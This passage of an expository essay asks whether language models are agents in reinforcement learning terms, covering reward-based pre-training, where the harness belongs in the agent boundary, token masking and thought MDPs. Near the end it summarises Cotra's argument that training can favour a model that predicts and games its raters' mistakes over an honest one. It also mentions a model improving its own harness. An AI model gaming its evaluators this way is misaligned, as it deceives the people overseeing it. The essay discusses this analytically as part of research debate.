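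The mathematics in Ortega and colleagues' account fits this picture. Let θ now stand for whatever the author of a text knows or wants. The model's prediction is then an average over possible authors:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \theta)$$

For example, a record of a chess game might be equally likely to come from a master or a beginner. A master would play a certain strong move 80% of the time and a beginner 20%. Once that move appears, the probability of a master rises to 0.8, and the model's next move is more likely to be strong. If the model itself generated the strong move at random, it in effect continues as if a master were playing because of its own random choice.

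This also shows a limit of the simulator view. A model can simulate an expert who confidently picks the left door, but it can't give the character the inside information that made the real expert reliable, so the character does no better than chance. When the context contains the relevant information, as a chess record does, the model can imitate the expert much more closely.

In terms of the interface, the simulator view offers two candidates for the agent, the model and the character it simulates. The thief's words and the model's output are the same tokens, so no observation of the text can separate them. However, "it wants to escape" helps predict the thief's lines only for as long as the story continues, and is useless for predicting what the model will write for someone else tomorrow. An observer who needs to predict one conversation therefore has good reason to treat the character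 as the agent, but that description is much less useful to an engineer who maintains the model across a million conversations.

### Agency by degrees

We can also ask how much agency the model has, instead of whether it has any. One candidate measure is empowerment, the influence of the model's actions on what it observes. In training this is zero. Suppose instead that the model can phrase a request to a user in two ways, and the user agrees 90% of the time to one and 50% of the time to the other. If the model uses both equally often, its choice of phrase carries about 0.15 bits of information about the reply. The same weights have no influence in training and a little with this user, so empowerment describes a model together with its environment.

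A scale of this kind suits the case better than a sharp line, but we would need several. A predictor scores high on learning and zero on influence during training, while in a conversation it has some influence but no lasting learning. A single ranking would require deciding how to weigh learning against influence, which is another choice of frame.

### Rewarding a model for good predictions

If a next-token predictor lacks only a reward to count as an agent, one is easy to add. Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving larger rewards for smaller losses, though it isn't clear to them why anyone would want to, because the new problem is harder. In general, a reinforcement learning task can't be turned into a supervised one.

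Treating next-token prediction as reinforcement learning can change the training objective, depending on how the action and reward are defined. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the corpus continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. If the action is the whole list of probabilities and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true token, the objective is the same as in ordinary training, and the best action is to give "tea" 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4. If the action is a single guess, rewarded with 1 when it is right, the best policy is to always guess "tea", which gets an average reward of 0.6, while guessing in proportion to the corpus gets 0.52. Learning is also slower with this reward, because the average push towards the right token shrinks in proportion to the token's current probability. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the push is a thousand times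 weaker than in ordinary training.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave this conversion a purpose with reinforcement pre-training, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts how a text continues. The model makes eight attempts at each position. An attempt earns 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely.

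Training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and used 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions. A smaller model filtered out tokens that were easy to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct next-token predictions on 200 held-out samples.

| 14-billion-parameter model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
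| Reasoning first, before the new training | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Reasoning first, after the new training | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Most of the rise from 3% to 45% probably reflects the model learning how to do the exercise, since changes to the prompt alone could double the untrained model's score. The gain over direct prediction, which is a more informative comparison, is between 3.3 and 4.1 percentage points. After later reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the model scored 58.3% with the new training and 52.7% without it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and didn't try the method on a model without prior training in reasoning.

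Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helped. If $c_t$ is the reasoning at position t, its reward is

$$r(c_t) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, it earns −0.69. Averaged over the true distribution of next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in the ordinary prediction loss. The method needs no filter for easy tokens, and the updates apply only to the tokens of the reasoning.

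RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the ordinarily trained model 39.9. RLP also did better than ordinary training that used the same amount of computation on 35 times as much text. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' own comparison, with equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9 and reinforcement pre-training 35.7.

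*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a third method, which rewards a model for predicting the next sentence. A second model judges whether the prediction matches the actual sentence in meaning. The method raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59.7% to 64.8%.

### What the gains can't prove

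These models may have improved because they learned to anticipate what comes next. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a similar case in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They rewarded a language model for predicting the result of an action in a text-based household game. The reward depended on the true result in one condition, on a result taken from an unrelated moment in another, and on a coin toss in a third. The table gives percentages for a version of the game that lists the permitted actions.

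| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| Match with the true result | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Match with an unrelated result | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on unrelated results made the model much worse at predicting but still tripled its success rate. In all three trained versions, the model failed to carry out an action on fewer than 20% of steps, down from 63%, so some of the gain may come from producing usable actions. Training on the true results helped a little with single attempts. Che and colleagues didn't test reinforcement pre-training or RLP, whose comparisons with ordinary training address a different doubt. But their result shows that a reward for prediction can improve behaviour without the model learning anything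 true about consequences.

### Whether the reward makes an agent

Negating a predictor's loss and calling it a reward can't turn the predictor into an agent. In the "tea" example with a logarithmic reward, the model would have the same weights and outputs under either description. If a reward were all that separated an agent from a predictor, anyone could turn a predictor into an agent by changing a sign in its description.

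Reinforcement pre-training and RLP change the training itself, not just its description. The model gets no examples of correct reasoning, so it has to try several lines of thought and learn from their scores, which is the kind of feedback that Barto and Dietterich associate with reinforcement learning. Each token of reasoning also changes the context for the next one, so the model's choices affect its later inputs even during training. During this training, the model therefore meets the textbook definition with respect to its reasoning, because it acts, receives a reward and learns from the result. Once training ends, it is in the same position as the pole balancer with frozen weights.

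Sutton's objection still applies to the text itself. Reasoning about the cat can help the model predict that the next token in the corpus is "mat", but it can't change that token, and the episode ends there. But when a model writes to a person, its words help cause the reply it is predicting.

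## A language model with tools: competing places for the boundary

A language model that can call a search engine influences what it reads next, because the results depend on its query. The reinforcement learning interface therefore suits such a model better than a predictor trained on finished text. The harness, the software around the model, finds the query in the model's output, sends it to the search engine, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. Researchers disagree about whether the harness belongs to the agent or to the environment, and their answers affect what they train and what they credit for a good result.

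### From one answer to many rounds

Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to language models by treating a whole answer as one action. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, often from a second model trained on human preferences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this as an MDP with a single step. In simplified notation, it is

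$$(\{x\},\ Y,\ P,\ r), \qquad T = 1, \quad \gamma = 1$$

The only state is the prompt x, and the set of actions Y contains all possible texts. Under the transition rule P, every action always ends the episode after T = 1 step, and the reward for the answer a is a single number r(a). They call this MDP degenerate because nothing the model does affects a later input.

A second formulation treats each token as an action. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines the state as the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, with a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, this differs very little from treating the whole answer as one action. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36,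 and its logarithm is the sum of the three tokens' logarithms, so the simplest learning rule makes the same update under either formulation. The formulations differ when the learner gives tokens unequal credit. If a critic's estimate of the chance of success rises from 40% before a certain token to 90% after it, that token can receive most of the credit.

With tools, the model acts over many rounds and sees only part of the world. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a POMDP:

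$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma, O)$$

The state now covers the whole world, including files the model hasn't opened, and the model receives an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. It can act by producing free text or by taking structured actions such as tool calls. It can receive rewards for partial progress as well as for finishing the task, and it maximises their discounted sum.

Zhang and colleagues add that text actions leave the environment unchanged. That is true of private reasoning, but a message can change the environment as much as a tool call can. For example, a customer who reads the model's reply may cancel an order.

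### One question under four descriptions

Suppose a user asks which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born. The model writes 20 tokens of reasoning, in which it decides to check her birthplace, and then a 5-token search query. The harness returns 150 tokens of search results, which give her birthplace as Warsaw. The model writes another 15 tokens of reasoning and a 5-token answer naming the Vistula.

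The single-action formulation can't describe this properly, because the search results would have to be part of the answer even though the model didn't write them. The table gives four descriptions that avoid this problem.

| Description | Actions | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Each of the 45 tokens the model wrote | The search engine and its results |
| Boundary at the model's output | Two: the reasoning with the query, and the reasoning with the answer | The harness and the search engine |
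| Boundary around model and harness | Reasoning steps, the search call and the answer | The search engine |
| Text as an environment | Tokens, a switch to the search environment, and the actions available there | The text so far and the search engine |

### The harness as environment

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its language models, puts the boundary at the point where the model generates text. Tools, memory and the harness are all environment. One action is one completion, meaning everything the model writes before the harness takes over again. It can include reasoning, a tool call, a request to manage the context or a message to another model. The state is the content of the context window, and the next state is

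$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $f_{\text{trans}}$ can be any function, including one that deletes half the context. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* makes a similar choice when it identifies the policy with the model's parameters.

With this boundary, training can change only the model's weights. Each pair of a context and a completion is one training sample, whether the harness extended the context or rewrote it. MiniMax assigns credit over the whole episode. Suppose the correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the first completion gets a penalty of 0.2 for mixing two languages, which MiniMax penalises. Without discounting, and before subtracting a baseline, the first completion is credited with 0.8 and the second with 1. The first completion gets credit for the answer even if its search was unnecessary because the model could already give Curie's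 birthplace.

The practical advantage is that engineers can train a model inside a harness whose code they can't see, since they need only the model's inputs and outputs. MiniMax reports using its system with hundreds of harnesses. The drawback is that training can't improve the harness. If the harness deletes a search result too early, the model can only learn to work around the deletion, for example by copying the important facts into its next completion.

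MiniMax calls this an MDP, but the context usually isn't a Markov state. If the model edits a file and the harness later deletes the record of that edit, two runs could have identical contexts but different files, and the same test command would succeed in one run and fail in the other. By the textbook's standards this is a POMDP, and the context is the agent's summary of its history. Unusually, the harness, which is part of the environment, writes that summary.

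MiniMax asked M2.7, the latest model in the series, to improve an internal programming harness. Over 100 rounds of analysing failures and changing the code, M2.7 raised performance on the company's own tests by 30%. If the boundary is at the model's output, M2.7 changed its environment, much as a robot might clear a corridor, but if the harness is part of the agent, the agent modified itself. The second description is natural enough that MiniMax's own system diagram labels the module containing the harness the "Agent Side".

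### The harness as part of the agent

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, draw the line further out. Their agent's policy combines the model with the harness, which they call a scaffold:

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = f(\pi_{\text{model}},\ \pi_{\text{harness}})$$

They also state that "Tools are part of the environment, not the agent". An engineer can now improve either part of the agent, by retraining the model or rewriting the harness. A success should be credited to the model and harness together until an experiment separates their effects.

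Ríos-García and colleagues paired three language models with two harnesses in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions, for more than 25,000 runs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict success. The language models' reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed. The researchers conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix such failures.

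The figure of 1.5% depends on which harnesses the experiment compared. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, while the other used a structured format for the calls. The surrounding logic was the same in both. The models differed much more, and included GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. If one harness had kept a full record and the other had deleted half of it, the harness might have explained far more. The experiment shows that these two harnesses were nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that the model determines performance in general.

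### One model, two scores

A larger difference between harnesses would make it harder to decide whether to attribute a score to the model or the harness. Suppose a company tests one model twice on the same games. The model scores 60% with a standard harness and 100% with one that manages the context better.

If the harness is part of the environment, one agent played in two environments, and the second was easier. The same runs can also be described as two agents playing the same games, with the second playing better, if the harness is part of the agent. Similarly, the best result that the self-driving car with a blurred camera could achieve depended on whether the camera counted as part of the agent.

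Each score belongs to the model and harness together, so the model can't be credited with 60 points and the second harness with the other 40. A harness with no model would presumably solve nothing, and the model can't press a button in a game without software to pass on its choice. The effect of a harness can also depend on the model. If a weaker model scored 5% with either harness, switching to the second would add nothing, although it adds 40 points to the stronger model's score.

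Anyone ranking models should therefore hold the harness fixed, though the ranking might change with a different one. A buyer should test a product with the harness it comes with. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define such a system as a language model plus a harness, and point out that the system can have an ability the model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare the harness's storage to a notebook that a person consults so reliably that some philosophers count it as part of the person's mind.

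### Text as an environment

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats language as the default environment in which a model acts. The state has three parts, $(h_t, e_t, z_t)$. The history $h_t$ is the text so far, $e_t$ records which environment is active, and $z_t$ is the hidden state of any tools. Writing a token is an action that changes the text.

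In ordinary tool use, the model never leaves this environment. It writes a query in a fixed format, and a separate program, the parser, turns the text into a tool call. The model gets no feedback from the tool until it has finished the whole call. Yue and colleagues argue that this may hamper performance and credit assignment. They instead add actions that aren't words. One such action switches the model to a calculator, where it can only press buttons until "=" returns it to language.

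This makes the decision to use a tool trainable as a separate action. A model that has never used the calculator may rarely try it, so Yue and colleagues create a second version of a run in which they force the switch to the calculator at a plausible point. When none of the ordinary runs for a problem succeeds, they train on the difference in reward between the two versions. If a run without the calculator gets a reward of 0 and its forced version gets 1, the forced version receives a credit of 1. MiniMax's method would instead credit completions for everything that followed them, whether or not the tool made a difference.

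On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the method beat models limited to ordinary tokens by 26.3%. In another task, the model learned to perfectly sort four numbers it couldn't see by comparing and swapping them. Both tasks suit a small set of actions. A search query can contain almost any words, so a search environment would need a far larger set, and much of the separation between language and tool would disappear.

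### Which tokens the model is responsible for

Training code for search models applies the textbook's control rule almost exactly, one token at a time. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason and search over several rounds, rewarding them only when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. Reasoning, queries, search results and answers form one continuous text, and the program marks each token I = 1 if the model generated it and I = 0 if it came from the search engine. The program masks tokens marked 0, so only the tokens the model generated count towards the training objective.

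Jin and colleagues introduced masking to keep training stable, but it also follows from the mathematics. The probability of the whole trace is a product of the model's token probabilities and the search engine's response probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t:\,I(y_t)=1} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \ \prod_{t:\,I(y_t)=0} P_{\text{env}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second product doesn't contain the model's weights θ, so it contributes nothing when the learner works out how to change them:

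$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t I(y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the trace about Marie Curie, the search engine supplied 150 of the 195 tokens that followed the question, so without masking, 77% of the tokens in the update would be search results. Training would then make the model more likely to write the retrieved passage itself after a correct answer and less likely to after a wrong one, even though the passage contains a true sentence about Curie's birthplace. When Jin and colleagues trained the base version of the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with and without masking, the masked version did consistently better. The model can still learn to use masked results, because they remain in the context and affect the probabilities of the tokens that count toward the update.

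Other search models follow the same rule. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes retrieved documents as observations that the model isn't meant to generate, and masks them. *R-Search* (2025) also masks the documents, but trains on the evidence the model writes down after reading them. The words "born in Warsaw" could appear twice in one trace, masked in the search results and trained on in the model's notes, because the rule depends on whether the model wrote them.

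If a completion contains neither a query nor an answer, the program of Jin and colleagues inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The rule assigns this text to the environment because the harness wrote it, but in the context it is easy to misclassify because it looks like the model's own thought. A next-token predictor can mistake its own guess for an expert's testimony, and here it could make the opposite mistake of taking the environment's words for its own.

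### Whether thinking is acting

Masking treats reasoning tokens and the final answer alike, because the model generated both. But reasoning doesn't fetch a document or press a button. Hanna and Corrado therefore add thoughts to the MDP as a separate kind of action. A thought MDP is

$$(\,\underbrace{S, A, p, r, \gamma}_{\text{acting}},\ \underbrace{\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, p_{\mathcal{T}}}_{\text{thinking}}\,)$$

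The first five parts are those of an ordinary MDP. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of thought states, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of thought actions, and $p_{\mathcal{T}}$ determines how thinking changes the thought state. At each step, the agent either thinks or acts. Thinking gives no reward and doesn't change the outside world, but the agent's next action can depend on the thought state.

They prove that an optimal policy never thinks, because if the agent thinks k times before acting, the value of its position is $\gamma^k$ times what it would have been had it taken the same action at once. The proof requires γ to be below 1, since otherwise delay would not reduce the value. It also assumes that no reward is negative, because an agent facing a penalty could put it off forever by thinking.

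A learner can still benefit from thinking before it reaches the optimum. It chooses a thought over every available action when

$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s, \tau') > r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s', \tau)] \quad \text{for every action } a$$

where τ is the present thought state and τ′ is the one that the thought leads to. In their example, an agent stands on a line of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. In one thought state its initial policy walks left, and in the other it walks right. After one round of improvement, the agent first switches its thought state and then walks right. After ten rounds it walks right immediately, whatever its thought state.

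Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models start out in the right condition for this. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after a text that worked through the partial sums. The text raised accuracy in every model, and in the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accuracy went from 5% to 96%. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a gain of that size would outweigh the delay of about 290 tokens of thought. Hanna and Corrado wrote the partial sums themselves, so the test shows that the models can use a good thought without showing that they would produce one.

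The proof also assumes that the agent can adopt any policy. But a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to choose the right first digit of a long sum without writing down intermediate results. For such a model, thinking could remain the best policy however long training lasted. Hanna and Corrado raise the related possibility that limits on an agent's capacity could make thinking more useful.

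When the thought MDP is applied to language, a token counts as a thought if it doesn't affect how the final answer is evaluated, so the same word can be a thought in one place and an action in another. A search query is harder to classify. It earns no reward directly and may leave the world unchanged, but it brings in information that the model couldn't have produced by thinking. The thought MDP can't represent this gain in information because its agent already observes the full state, so the query has to count as an ordinary action in a POMDP.

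Whether a token counts as a thought can also depend on how the model is trained. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes rewards for well-structured reasoning steps and for finishing quickly. Reasoning that directly affects the reward is no longer a thought by Hanna and Corrado's definition, even if no user ever reads it. Under MiniMax's boundary, the harness is part of the environment, so the environment controls whether earlier reasoning stays in the agent's context. MiniMax found that its model did consistently better when the harness kept that reasoning than when it deleted it between rounds.

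### When the rewards stop

Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed and its answers receive no score, so it no longer meets the textbook definition. The same applies to the game-playing program DQN if someone freezes its weights after it has learned Pong. It keeps returning the ball but no longer learns from the points it wins.

Freezing the weights leaves the network's inputs unchanged, because the reward was never one of them. During training, DQN received screens, and a separate program used the changes in score to adjust the network's weights. The program that trained the search models checked each answer only after the model had finished writing it. In both cases the textbook's agent, which receives a reward at every step, was the network together with the program that trained it.

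Of the two frozen networks, only DQN still uses a forecast of reward to choose its output. It estimates the future reward of each possible move and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. A language model trained with Jin and colleagues' methods outputs only token probabilities. One of those methods, PPO, trains a separate critic to forecast rewards, but the model doesn't need the critic to write an answer. The other, GRPO, has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same question.

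Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect a trained network to pursue reward. Reward determines which computations training strengthens. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing information about the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may come to pursue tidy rooms, or something close to that, without ever representing the button. On this view, a model that no longer receives rewards keeps whatever aims it acquired in training.

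One reply to Turner's argument is that it depends on how the agent chooses actions. AIXI chooses them by adding up predicted rewards, so reward is its goal by construction. DQN comes close to this. The argument is most persuasive for networks that training adjusts directly, without requiring them to predict reward.

A second reply concerns what training selects for. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that human raters make mistakes, so a model that works out what they will reward can score higher than one that is simply honest and helpful. If the answer key for the search questions is wrong 2% of the time, a model that always gives the true answer scores 98%, while one that predicts the key scores 100%. Training favours the second model, provided the first sometimes happens to give one of the key's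 wrong answers and is rewarded for it. Turner can respond that this condition may not hold, since training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. And a model that has learned to predict the key doesn't necessarily have a high score as its goal.

A frozen model can also belong to a system that keeps learning. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy. If the harness saves a note that a certain website is unreliable, the system may search elsewhere next week with the same weights. The learning then happens in the harness's storage, so the system meets their definition only if the harness is part of the agent. Feedback can also reach the weights, more slowly, when developers train on users' reactions, as MiniMax does for role-play. A user's complaint about an answer may then change the next version of the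 model, but not the version that wrote the answer.
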